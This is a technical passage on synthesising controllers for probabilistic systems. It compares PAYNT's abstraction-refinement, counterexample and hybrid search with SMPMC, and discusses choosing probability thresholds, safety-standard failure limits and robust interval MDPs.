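The threshold also affects the size of conflicts. The 2019 experiments used thresholds that no candidate could meet, so the program had to rule out the whole design space. The table gives the speedup over checking candidates one by one, with each threshold expressed as a fraction of the lowest value any candidate achieves.

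| Model | Candidates | Average states per chain | Limit | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power manager | 260,000 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Power manager | 260,000 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 23 |
| Network intrusion | 6.8 million | 500 | 0.7 | 2,200 |
| Network intrusion | 6.8 million | 500 | 0.8 | 250 |
| Network intrusion | 6.8 million | 500 | 0.9 | 5 |
| Grid | 1,800 | 100,000 | 0.98 | 3 |

If a candidate misses a limit by a wide margin, a small part of its chain is enough to show the violation, but if it misses narrowly, almost every rule is needed. The search works best when each parameter affects one region of the chain, because parameters that affect states everywhere are hard to leave out of a conflict. Chain size matters much less, because larger chains slow both methods about equally.

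An engineer can also rule out combinations in advance. Without such constraints, the intrusion sketch would have about 6·10¹¹ candidates instead of 6.8 million.

### Finding conflicts quickly

Finding a smallest counterexample is NP-complete. The 2019 program still looked for minimal ones, using an optimising solver that may need exponentially many model-checking runs. Its developers noticed that this search wasted a lot of time when even the smallest conflict was large.

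Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced it with a greedy method. The method starts with an empty conflict and keeps only the states that depend on no parameters. It treats all other states optimistically and checks whether the kept states are enough to prove the failure. If not, it picks a reachable state just outside the kept part, preferably one that depends on few new parameters, adds those parameters to the conflict and checks again. This takes at most about one check per parameter.

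For "d with left" at λ = 0.95, the program first keeps only the goal and crash states. Since s0 counts as a success, the bound is 1. After the program adds "open", the bound drops to 0.9 and the search for a conflict ends.

In a maze benchmark, the exact method took between 0.25 and 2.6 seconds per counterexample, depending on the threshold, and the greedy method took about 0.01 seconds. But the greedy conflicts were much larger: at the easier threshold, they contained 55% of the parameters on average, compared with 21% for the exact method.

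### Borrowing bounds from the abstraction

Conflicts are often too large because the program treats success outside the critical part as certain. For example, if λ were 0.85, the bound of 0.9 for action d would no longer prove a failure. The program would have to add "narrow" to the conflict and would then remove only one candidate at a time.

The abstraction provides better numbers. Its upper bounds on the probability of success are 0.9 from s1 and 0.95 from s2. With these values in place of 1, action d succeeds with probability at most

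0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.83.

This is below 0.85, so "open = d" is again a conflict by itself. For an upper limit on crashes, the program uses the lowest crash probabilities instead.

At λ = 0.85, the program checks the MDP once, and the MDP's maximum of 0.9125 is inconclusive. The program then needs to test "c with left", "c with right" and either candidate with d. Without the bounds, it would test all four candidates.

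The bounds also fix a weakness that the 2019 paper describes. Suppose the first parameter has 100 options and all of them lead to certain failure. A counterexample comes from one concrete candidate, so it always contains that candidate's option, and the program has to rule out the 100 options one at a time. The abstraction covers all the options together and shows that the choice doesn't matter.

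The bounds help much more in some cases than in others. For a controller that balances a pole, they reduced the average conflict from 87% of the parameters to 16%, or from about 15 of the 17 parameters to about three. For Herman's protocol with a threshold close to the best achievable value, they reduced it only from 88% to 87%.

### The hybrid method

PAYNT's hybrid method alternates between the two kinds of search. It takes a set of candidates and checks the corresponding MDP. If the result is inconclusive, it tests single candidates from the set for a limited time, using the bounds from the MDP check. If candidates remain when the time is up, it splits the set. The smaller sets have tighter bounds, which lead to smaller conflicts.

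The program sets the time limit according to how well each method has worked so far. Let τ_A and τ_C be the total time it has spent on abstraction and on counterexamples, and let η_A and η_C be the number of candidates that each has removed per second. The next round of counterexample search gets

τ_A · η_C / η_A − τ_C

seconds. Suppose the program has spent 10 seconds on abstraction and 12 on counterexamples. If counterexamples have removed candidates three times as fast, the next round lasts 10 × 3 − 12 = 18 seconds. If they have been only half as fast, the result is negative and they get no time.

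In 2021, the hybrid method was faster than either method alone in all ten main tests. For a version of Herman's protocol with 3.1 million candidates, it cut the time needed to find the best one from a day to minutes. Abstraction refinement has since improved, mainly through better splitting, and the comparison is now less one-sided. Andriushchenko and colleagues report these times for the 2025 version of PAYNT, with a limit of 30 minutes:

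| Model | Abstraction refinement | Counterexamples | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid | 12 s | 1 s | 3 s |
| Power manager, one queue | 110 s | 757 s | 138 s |
| Herman's protocol | 61 s | no answer | 18 s |
| Two agents meeting | 532 s | no answer | 640 s |
| Refuelling, two nodes | 104 s | no answer | under 1 s |

Searching with counterexamples alone works well on grids, where the abstract MDP is much larger than the chain of any one candidate. On most other models, this search removes a large part of the design space with small conflicts, then makes little progress on the rest, where it finds only large conflicts. Adding a few counterexamples to abstraction refinement can greatly reduce the number of checks. On the refuelling model, abstraction refinement alone checked 76,000 sets, while the hybrid method needed 61 sets and two single candidates.

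The hybrid method is rarely much slower than the better of the other two, so it is a sensible default for an unfamiliar problem. However, it does not support every kind of specification. For example, the version in these tests could not maximise an expected reward.

### The power manager

The power-manager study applies an exhaustive search to a realistic design. Requests arrive at random and wait in a queue, and the device loses any that arrive when the queue is full. The device uses the least power when asleep and the most when active. Only the active mode processes requests, and it sometimes fails. Switching modes takes a random amount of time. The system shuts down with probability 0.001 at each step, so it receives 648.5 requests on average.

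The goal is to use as little power as possible while losing at most one request on average. A longer queue loses fewer requests but uses more power, so the longest queue is not necessarily the best.

PAYNT searched the 16,200 candidates in about 3 minutes. The best one has a queue with room for six requests. It idles when the queue is at most about 10% full, which here means empty, and is otherwise active, so it never sleeps. It loses 0.617 requests on average, fewer than one in a thousand. A simple safe design, with room for ten requests and the device always active, uses about 7% more power.

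The larger sketch has over 43 million candidates, and its chains are more than ten times as large. It has separate queues for high-priority and low-priority requests and a longer operating time. PAYNT explored it in about 6.5 hours, while plain enumeration would take a month or more. The best design uses 30% less power than a device that is always active.

PAYNT spent most of those 6.5 hours seeking the last fraction of a percent of improvement. When the researchers allowed a tolerance of 0.2%, it finished in 7 minutes with a design whose power use is provably within that margin of the optimum. The tolerance helps because PAYNT can discard any set of candidates that could improve only slightly on the best design found so far. An engineer who is still changing the sketch would probably prefer the quick answer.

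### Comparisons with specialised methods

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared PAYNT with methods built for particular kinds of problem. For POMDPs with a limit on expected cost, they used published results for two numerical optimisation methods, which produce randomised controllers. On the model Query-s3, PAYNT's controller earned a reward of 509.5, against 344.1 and 261.2 for the other two. On a model with a cost limit of 18, the controllers from both other methods exceeded the limit, with costs of 19.4 and 19.9, whereas PAYNT accepts only controllers that stay within it.

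For teams of two agents, PAYNT was compared with InfJESP, which repeatedly improves one agent's controller while keeping the other's fixed. On a task where the agents push boxes together, PAYNT took 46 seconds to find a pair of two-node controllers that scored 224.7, better than any previously known result. InfJESP took 654 seconds to reach 219.2, with controllers of 85 and 89 nodes. But small controllers are an advantage only if the task does not need much memory. On a version of the meeting problem with discounted rewards, InfJESP found the better pair, scoring −6 against PAYNT's −7.52, although it took about three and a half hours and PAYNT took under eight minutes.

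### Checking partial candidates with a SAT solver

Counterexample-guided search proposes a complete candidate and, if it fails, identifies which of its values caused the failure. SAT modulo probabilistic model checking (SMPMC) checks for failures before the candidate is complete. Heck, Macák and colleagues published the method in November 2025 in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*.

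In SMPMC, the solver Z3 fixes the parameters one at a time. After each new value, the model checker Storm solves the MDP with the remaining parameters free and the colours ignored. If the highest probability of success is below λ, the values fixed so far form a conflict. The solver records the conflict, backtracks and never tries that combination again.

SMPMC then shrinks the conflict by dropping every parameter that no reachable state depends on. In the paper's example, a beetle on a small grid must move in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour. The solver has chosen north on yellow tiles, south on red and west on blue, and has not yet chosen a direction for green. With these choices, the beetle never reaches a red tile, and it never reaches the target whatever it does on green tiles. The conflict is therefore "yellow = north, blue = west". Finding it only requires searching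 the graph of reachable states, which takes far less computation than looking for a smallest counterexample.

The order in which the solver fixes parameters matters for the same reason as PAYNT's choice of where to split. For the small robot with λ = 0.8, starting with "narrow" takes two checks and starting with "open" takes six. To choose where to split, PAYNT looks at where the MDP's best controller is inconsistent. SMPMC does not yet use such information from the model checker, and doing so might make it faster.

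SMPMC's main advantage is that its solver can handle any constraint that an engineer can write as a logical formula over the parameters, including those that colours cannot express. For example, a formula can require the controller to fit into a decision tree with a given number of nodes.

### Controllers that work in every environment

SMPMC can also search for one controller that reaches λ in each of several environments without knowing which one it is in. For example, the small robot may be in environment A, the original model, or environment B, where action c leads to s1 with probability 0.2 instead of 0.6 and to s2 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2.

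| Candidate | Success in A | Success in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c with left | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| c with right | 0.6125 | 0.8375 |
| d with left | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| d with right | 0.63 | 0.63 |

With λ = 0.62, only "d with right" works in both environments, but an engineer who optimised for A or B alone would not choose it because it is not the best candidate in either.

To find such a controller, the solver proposes a candidate and then searches for an environment where it fails. Here it might propose "c with left", find that it fails in B, and record this as a conflict. It might then reject "c with right" because of A, and find no environment where "d with right" fails. The solver can rule out failures in a whole group of environments at once if the lowest probability over the group is at least λ.

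### Results on 372 problems

Heck and colleagues tested SMPMC on 372 problems, each with a limit of 30 minutes and 16 GB of memory. They compared it with PAYNT and with a simpler approach that writes the whole problem, including all the probabilities, as one formula for Z3. The table shows in brackets how many problems each method solved that no other method did.

| Problem class | Problems | SMPMC | Best PAYNT method | Single formula |
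| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small decision tree for every environment | 112 | 77 (53) | not supported | 24 (0) |
| Extra constraints, one environment | 72 | 54 (1) | 54 (1), counterexamples | 31 (0) |
| Every environment, no extra constraints | 82 | 43 (16) | 43 (16), abstraction refinement | 7 (0) |
| One environment, no extra constraints | 106 | 88 (5) | 86 (8), abstraction refinement | 30 (0) |

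SMPMC solved 262 problems, but its lead comes almost entirely from the first class. No earlier tool could handle these problems, so the researchers could compare it only with the single formula. In the other three classes, SMPMC solved 185 problems and PAYNT solved 183 using its best method for each class. The researchers had to extend PAYNT themselves for the third class.

In the last class, PAYNT's counterexample and hybrid methods solved only 24 and 23 problems, but they did not support 57 of the 106. These numbers are therefore a poor guide to how well the hybrid method performs on problems it supports.

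SMPMC and PAYNT often fail on different problems, so an engineer with two processor cores could run both in parallel. For a small maze with two memory nodes and about a billion candidates, SMPMC proved in 5.5 seconds that none reached the threshold, while PAYNT's abstraction refinement had no answer after 30 minutes. For a large drone model with about 10⁹⁵⁸ memoryless candidates, abstraction refinement found a suitable controller in 13 seconds and SMPMC did not find one.

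In Rocks-6-4, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6-by-6 grid without knowing where they are, and each possible arrangement of the rocks is a separate environment. SMPMC proved in 1 second that no tree with one node works, and in 16 seconds that no tree with three nodes does. It took about four minutes to find a five-node tree that works, which has two tests and three actions. The robot slips to the left of its direction of travel with probability 0.1, and the controller uses these slips to move in a spiral that eventually covers the whole grid.

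An earlier algorithm searched for a controller with no limit on its shape and failed, although its developers knew that one existed. SMPMC also found none in 30 minutes when it searched all memoryless controllers, of which there are more than 10³²⁸. Limiting the controller to five nodes made the problem much easier because it left far fewer candidates. A strict limit on shape can therefore make a controller easier to find as well as easier to read, as long as some controller of that shape works.

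### Other tools from 2026

Some recent work speeds up the analysis of a single large MDP instead of reducing the number of candidates. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou, 2026) divides the states into blocks, solves each block separately using the current values of neighbouring states, and then splits the blocks in which the values differ most. In a warehouse, for instance, the crowded aisles would be divided more finely than the open floor. On models with up to a million states, the paper's tool was up to twice as fast as PRISM. It handles controllers that see the full state, so it does not itself solve the problem of limited observation. It also stops when the values barely change, so a search would need a separate sound bound before using its results to discard candidates.

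Other researchers learn a controller instead of searching exhaustively. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this approach, and Chakraborty and colleagues combine sampling, learning and model checking. A learned finite-state controller can be far larger than any that PAYNT or SMPMC could find by search. But if it fails to reach λ, another controller might still reach it, as is also true of the controllers that Bork and colleagues learn from belief exploration.

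## Choosing the probability threshold

The small robot's four candidates reach the goal with probabilities 0.725, 0.63, 0.6125 and 0.53, so a threshold λ of 0.5 accepts all of them and 0.75 accepts none. λ also affects how long the search takes. The table shows the number of checks that abstraction refinement needs if it splits on "narrow" and examines the "left" half first.

| λ | Candidates that pass | Checks to find one or rule out all | Checks to sort all four |
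| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One check is enough if λ is below 0.33 or above 0.9125, the bounds for the whole set of candidates. A threshold close to a candidate's probability also requires more precise arithmetic. For "c with left", interval iteration takes one round to decide whether the probability meets λ = 0.5 and six rounds for λ = 0.7249.

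### Cost on larger problems

In their 2021 experiments, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the hybrid method on each model with two different limits, each too strict for any candidate to meet. The method always took longer with the limit closer to the achievable values: 33 seconds instead of 6 for a grid, 76 instead of 23 for a power manager, and 29 instead of 9 for Herman's protocol.

Sorting all candidates usually takes the most computation when many fall on each side of the threshold. Češka and colleagues sorted 1,024 configurations of a body sensor network, which detects medical emergencies, by whether their reliability met the threshold λ. With λ = 0.985, 30 configurations passed and the program needed 97 checks. With λ = 0.965, 480 passed and it needed 321.

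For example, suppose a simplified design has ten parameters, each with one right and one wrong value, and its reliability depends only on the number of wrong values. The program can split on only one parameter at a time. Even with perfect bounds, it has to divide the design space into 11 sets to isolate the single best candidate, 55 sets to separate the candidates with at most one wrong value, and 462 sets to separate those with at most five. Češka and colleagues add that designers usually care most about thresholds near the optimum, where sorting takes less computation.

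Showing that a threshold is unattainable can still take many checks. For a version of Herman's protocol with 576 candidates, the program needed 515 checks to show that none was fast enough, hardly fewer than testing them one by one. The MDP's best controllers used a different coin at each station, which no real candidate can do, so they were little help in deciding where to split.

### Finding the best controller

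A search for the best controller starts with λ = 0, sets λ to the success probability of each better candidate it finds, and ends when no candidate can beat the last one. The program can sometimes raise λ before it finds a candidate. For the small robot, the first check shows that every candidate succeeds with probability at least 0.33, so λ can rise to 0.33 immediately.

Much of the computing time goes into proving that no better candidate exists. For the version of Herman's protocol with 3.1 million candidates, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 16.8 minutes to find the best candidate and prove it optimal. Proving only that no candidate beats a limit just below the protocol's best achievable time took 13.4 minutes.

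Accepting a result within 5% of the optimum cut the time to 5.1 minutes. The saving can be much larger, as with the two-queue power manager. When maximising a probability with this tolerance, the program discards every set of candidates whose upper bound is at most 1.05v, where v is the best probability found so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no candidate's probability exceeds 1.05v. The tolerance does not weaken the guarantee for the accepted controller, because the model checker still computes that controller's probability.

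The best controller can be less useful than one that leaves the system a choice of actions. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) describe a robot that needs 3.5 moves on average if it always takes the best route. If the engineer allows an average of five moves, the robot can start by going either south or east and still meet the limit, so it has an alternative if one route becomes blocked.

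### Requiring probability 1

When λ = 1, it matters only which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. A memoryless controller reaches the goal with probability 1 exactly if, from every state it can reach, some path leads to the goal. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) encodes this condition as a logical formula and uses a SAT solver to search for a controller that satisfies it.

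This also makes randomised controllers easier to handle. For λ = 1, the result depends only on which actions have a positive probability, so the small robot has three options for each observation: one action, the other, or a random choice between them. That gives nine controllers to check instead of infinitely many. All nine can crash, so none passes. They would still fail even if every crash had a probability of one in a billion. Treszkai and Belle give a simpler example, in which the only action is a coin flip that leads either to the goal or to a dead end.

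*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains that a controller can reach its goal with probability 1 even if some infinite runs miss it, as long as those runs have a total probability of zero. For example, a robot that retries a failed grip until it succeeds could in theory fail forever, but this has probability zero. Satisfying "never crash" with probability 1 does mean that no run can crash, because a crash happens after finitely many steps, so any possible crash has a positive probability.

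Requiring a probability arbitrarily close to 1 is different from requiring exactly 1. The robot in front of the closed door can exceed any λ below 1 if it has enough memory to wait, but it can never reach 1. If controllers can have unlimited memory, an algorithm can decide whether one of them reaches a goal with probability exactly 1, but no algorithm can always decide whether they can get arbitrarily close. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two questions have the same answer if every visited state has some chance of being revealed to the controller. Both are then decidable in exponential time.

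Chatterjee and colleagues argue that λ = 1 is sometimes the natural requirement, for example when every thread in a randomised scheduler must eventually make progress. They also point out that a threshold below 1 is hard to choose when the model is imprecise. With λ = 1, the engineer does not have to estimate each probability but still has to decide which ones are zero. The guarantee can be false if the model omits a rare failure, but there may be no controller that meets the requirement if the model includes every conceivable failure.

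The same problem arises with shields, which are programs that block an agent's unsafe actions while it runs. A classical shield blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state, however unlikely, and may therefore block most actions (Heck, Macák et al., *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026).

Allowing some risk makes shielding harder. Heck and colleagues give an example that, in robot terms, involves a robot entering one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the limit on the crash probability is 0.5. A controller can take the shortcut in one room without exceeding the limit, but not in both. When the robot is about to take the shortcut in the first room, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done in the second. If the shield allows both shortcuts, some controllers will exceed the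 limit, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a controller that respects the limit. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can always guarantee such a limit without ever interfering with controllers that already meet it. With a limit of zero, the shield can block both shortcuts.

### Several thresholds at once

An engineer may also want to limit a quantity such as the average number of steps until the run ends. Action c sometimes leaves the small robot in s0, so starting with c takes more steps on average.

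| Candidate | Probability of reaching the goal | Average number of steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c with left | 0.725 | 2.25 |
| c with right | 0.6125 | 2.25 |
| d with left | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| d with right | 0.63 | 1.9 |

Only "c with left" and "d with right" are worth considering, because every other candidate is less likely to succeed than one of these two and no faster. These two form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. If the engineer requires a success probability of at least 0.7 and an average of at most two steps, no candidate meets both requirements, although each can be met separately.

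Randomisation can fill gaps in the curve. No single candidate succeeds with probability at least 0.65 and takes at most two steps on average. But a robot that uses "c with left" on a random quarter of its runs and "d with right" on the rest succeeds with probability 0.654 and takes 1.99 steps on average. This guarantee is an average over the random choice, and on the runs that use "d with right" the probability of success is still only 0.63.

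Comparing the values a controller achieves with the required values shows which requirement is limiting it. In the maze study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a controller must average at least 10 visits to coins and at most 7 to dangerous cells. The three-node controller averages 10.84 and 6. The four-node controller, which reaches the goal slightly more often, averages 10.002 and 6.02. It barely meets the coin requirement, so an engineer who wants a higher chance of reaching the goal should first ask whether 10 visits are necessary.

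Extra requirements need not slow the search much, because each gives the program another way to rule out a set. On a smaller version of Herman's protocol, adding a second requirement increased the hybrid method's time from 7 to 8 seconds and abstraction refinement's time from 30 to 38 seconds.

### Risk per run and over a lifetime

A probability threshold such as 0.99 usually refers to a single run. If runs are independent, a robot that succeeds with probability 0.99 on each run completes 100 runs without a failure with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To succeed on all n runs with probability Λ, it needs a success probability of Λ^(1/n) on each run.

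| Number of runs | Probability that all succeed, at 0.99 per run | Probability needed per run for 0.99 overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.99999 |

Runs are often not independent. For example, one worn wheel can cause failures all week. A more cautious calculation adds up the failure probabilities of the runs. If each run fails with probability at most ε, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is at most n · ε, whether or not the runs are independent. An ε of 0.0001 therefore keeps the overall failure probability over 100 runs to at most 0.01.

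For a machine that runs continuously, a failure rate per hour is more natural. If the rate is a constant r, the probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). This probability approaches zero as T grows, so a "never crash" requirement needs a time limit, such as one shift or the machine's planned lifetime.

### Thresholds from safety standards

Safety integrity levels are one source of thresholds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that these levels specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and that several technical standards for safety-critical systems rely on them. The international standard IEC 61508 has four levels. For a safety function that operates continuously, level 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour and level 4 fewer than 10⁻⁸. For a rarely needed function, such as an emergency shutdown, the average probability of failure when it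 is needed must be below 0.1 for level 1 and below 0.0001 for level 4.

The thresholds in this report's examples are far less strict. A robot that makes ten runs an hour and succeeds on each with probability 0.99 fails about 0.1 times per hour. If every failure were dangerous, this rate would be 10,000 times the level 1 limit. Most failed runs may be harmless, so the engineer needs a separate specification for the dangerous ones. Checking that specification takes higher precision, because a probability computed with an error of one in a million can't show that a limit of one in a billion is met.

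Aviation limits each failure condition that could cause a catastrophe to a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from an overall objective of less than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Dividing this objective equally among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft gives 10⁻⁹ for each. If an aircraft type flies 100 million hours in total, a failure condition exactly at this limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once.

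Engineers calculate an average probability of failure per flight hour, as described in *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on system safety. The result can depend on the length of the flight. In an example from MathPages, two systems have the same probability of catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight, and both just meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The risk from one system grows with flight time, so it still meets the limit on two-hour flights. The other has a fixed risk per flight, as a system used only for landing might, so its average hourly risk on two-hour flights is five times the limit.

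Regulators do not rely on probabilities alone. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), designers should assume that any single component can fail during a flight, however unlikely, and the aircraft must still be able to continue and land safely. An engineer could apply the same idea to a robot by rechecking the controller in a model where a sensor has already failed.

### Lowering the threshold until something passes

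If no candidate reaches 0.75, an engineer can lower λ to 0.7, accept "c with left" and present a certificate that does not mention the earlier attempt. The certificate is still valid because the probability that a model checker computes does not depend on how many thresholds the engineer has tried, whereas repeating a statistical test until it passes makes its result misleading. But after lowering λ, the engineer no longer has an independent reason to believe that 0.7 is good enough.

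One remedy is to fix λ before the search, based on how much harm is acceptable. If no candidate passes, the engineer has to improve the robot or change its task. For the small robot, the full-observation bound is 0.9125, so better sensors could make λ = 0.75 achievable, but not λ = 0.95.

A threshold fixed in advance can still be somewhat arbitrary. The aviation limit, for example, depends on the assumption of 100 failure conditions. A fixed threshold can also produce an unnecessarily weak controller if the search stops at the first success. With λ = 0.6, a search might return "c with right" at 0.6125, even though the better "c with left" is in the same design space. It therefore seems best to treat λ as a minimum and, if there is time, keep searching for the best controller above it.

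Another remedy is to report the whole trade-off curve, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. The small robot's curve has only two points, but for larger problems the engineer may need a separate search for each point. Somebody still has to decide which point is acceptable.

### How bad the failures are

A bound on the probability of success treats all failures alike, whether a robot stops in a corridor or falls down a staircase. The following table compares three hypothetical controllers, each of which causes a fixed amount of damage when it fails.

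| Controller | Probability of failure | Damage per failure | Expected damage per run | Average damage in the worst 1% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| B | 0.04 | 10,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| C | 0.0005 | 10,000 | 5 | 500 |

All three pass with λ = 0.95, and B has a higher probability of success than A, although it causes 80 times as much damage on average. A limit on expected damage would exclude B but could not distinguish A from C, whose failures are rare but severe. The conditional value at risk, in the last column, does distinguish them. It is the average damage over the worst runs, which make up a chosen fraction of all runs. A smaller fraction gives more weight to rare disasters.

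Expected values can also hide differences between runs. A controller can meet a limit on average cost by going far over it in some situations and staying under it in others. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that controllers with such constraints can behave in unintuitive ways, which is undesirable in safety-critical applications. They mention recursively constrained POMDPs as an alternative, in which the limits depend on what has happened so far.

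A simpler approach is to set a separate threshold for each kind of failure. Aviation guidance, for example, allows about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failure conditions, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. An engineer could allow a robot to stop before reaching its goal on 5% of runs, damage property on one run in 10,000 and injure someone on one in 100 million. The methods for several thresholds can handle these limits directly if the model distinguishes the three kinds of failure.

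## When the model's probabilities are estimated

At λ = 0.7, "c with left" passes with a success probability of 0.725, assuming that going left from s1 succeeds with probability 0.9. If the true probability is 0.85, the controller succeeds with probability (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.6875, which is below λ, so the guarantee is false. The model checker's arithmetic is still correct and a certificate would be valid, but only for a model that does not match the robot.

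The effect of an error in a probability depends on how often the robot visits the state where that probability applies. The robot passes through s1 on 75% of its runs and through s2 on 25%. An error of 0.05 in the success probability of "left" therefore changes the result by 0.0375 at s1, but only by 0.0125 at s2.

Errors in the estimated probabilities can also build up over a long run. A patrol robot that crashes with probability 0.001 per step survives 500 steps with probability 0.61, but if the crash probability is 0.002, it survives with probability only 0.37. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention a real example, a circuit design that tolerates defective components. Model checking showed how much slight changes in component reliability mattered and exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of the design.

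### Intervals and the worst case

An engineer who does not know a probability exactly can give the model checker an interval. If "left" succeeds from s1 with a probability in [0.85, 0.95], then "c with left" succeeds with a probability in [0.6875, 0.7625]. So "c with left" certainly meets λ = 0.68, but the engineer cannot tell whether it meets λ = 0.7.

An MDP with intervals in place of exact probabilities is an interval MDP. It is the most common kind of robust MDP, a model that allows a whole set of transition probabilities. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe such a model as a game. The controller chooses actions, and an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the probabilities from the allowed set so as to make the controller do as badly as possible. For a single candidate, the equations of the induced chain become

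x(s) = min Σ p(s′ | s) · x(s′), where the minimum is over all allowed probabilities p.

Robust value iteration solves these equations in the usual way, but it also finds the minimum in every round. This is easy when the probabilities are given as intervals. The program first assigns every next state the lower end of its interval. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest value and raising each state's probability to the upper end of its interval before moving on.

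Suppose every probability in the small robot's model could be off by 0.05 in either direction. Under "c with left", the worst values for s1 and s2 are 0.85 and 0.15. Action c leads to s1 with probability at least 0.55, and to s2 and back to s0 with probability at least 0.15 each. In the worst case, the remaining 0.15 goes to the states with the lowest values first. In the first round s0 has the value 0, so it gets 0.1, the most its range allows, and s2 gets the other 0.05. From the second round on, s2 has the lowest value, so the probabilities are 0.55 for s1, 0.25 for s2 and 0.2 for s0. The values for s0 are 0.4975, 0.6045, 0.6259 and so on, rising towards 0.631. Giving the remainder to the states with the highest values first produces the best case.

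| Candidate | Original model | Worst case | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c with left | 0.725 | 0.631 | 0.819 |
| c with right | 0.6125 | 0.534 | 0.691 |
| d with left | 0.53 | 0.443 | 0.623 |
| d with right | 0.63 | 0.540 | 0.725 |

With λ = 0.6, the program can accept "c with left". With λ = 0.7, it can reject "c with right" and "d with left", but it cannot decide about the other two. More iterations do not help, because only better data can narrow these ranges.

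A probability interval that starts at zero needs special care. Suppose a robot retries a failed grip until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with a probability in [0.001, 0.1], the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1 even in the worst case, but if the interval is [0, 0.1], the worst-case probability of eventual success is 0. Standard methods therefore require each transition either to be impossible or to have a positive minimum probability. PRISM and Storm support basic checks of interval MDPs. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the automaton method to interval MDPs for all LTL specifications, and finds that the structure of the intervals determines how far the classical techniques still apply.

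### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The calculation above takes the worst case separately for each state and action, but real uncertainties often have a common cause. Suppose a drone is equally likely to have to fly east or west. Because of an unknown wind, it succeeds with probability p in one direction and 1 − p in the other, where p is between 0.3 and 0.7. Its overall probability of success is 0.5 whatever the wind. Taking the worst case separately for each direction gives 0.3 for both, so the calculated overall probability is 0.3.

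The guarantee is still correct in such cases, but it may be so weak that every candidate fails. Taking the connections into account takes much more computation. According to Suilen and colleagues, evaluating a fixed controller for discounted rewards takes polynomial time if the transition probabilities in each state vary independently within convex sets such as intervals, but is NP-hard if the probabilities in different states can depend on each other.

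A model may also let the uncertain values change during a run. *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle whose steering sensitivity and drag are constant but known only approximately. The paper's model lets both numbers change at every step, which is pessimistic. Keeping them fixed but unknown would turn the problem into one with partial observation, which is far harder to solve.

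This makes no difference for a memoryless controller and independent intervals, because nature has a single worst choice in each state and can repeat it at every visit. A controller with several memory nodes can visit the same state in different nodes, and the program then lets nature use a different probability in each node. The worst case it computes may therefore be lower than any fixed set of probabilities could produce.

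### Getting intervals from data

To estimate a probability, an engineer can try an action n times and count how often each outcome occurs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency is off by ε or more:

P(|estimate − true value| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), rounded up.

| Error below | Confidence | Trials needed |
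| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1,060 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |

Higher confidence costs little, but an error limit five times smaller takes 25 times as many trials.

A model contains many probabilities, and the guarantee depends on all their intervals being correct at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide δ among the intervals. The small robot's model has six state-action pairs, with ten probabilities to estimate (three each for c and d, and one for each way of leaving s1 and s2). For an overall confidence of 95%, each interval needs a confidence of 99.5%, which takes 1,199 trials per pair, or 7,194 in total. For the trials in s1 and s2, the engineer has to place the robot in the right state, since the robot cannot tell the two apart.

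If the observed frequencies equaled the original model's probabilities, the engineer would get the ranges in the table of candidates above. The result is a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee that, with confidence 1 − δ, the controller succeeds with probability at least λ. The threshold λ applies to the robot's future runs, while δ applies to the data already collected. If an engineer repeated the procedure many times with new data, at most a fraction δ of the repetitions would produce a wrong interval. A company that issues 100 such guarantees at δ = 0.05 should be prepared for about five to be false.

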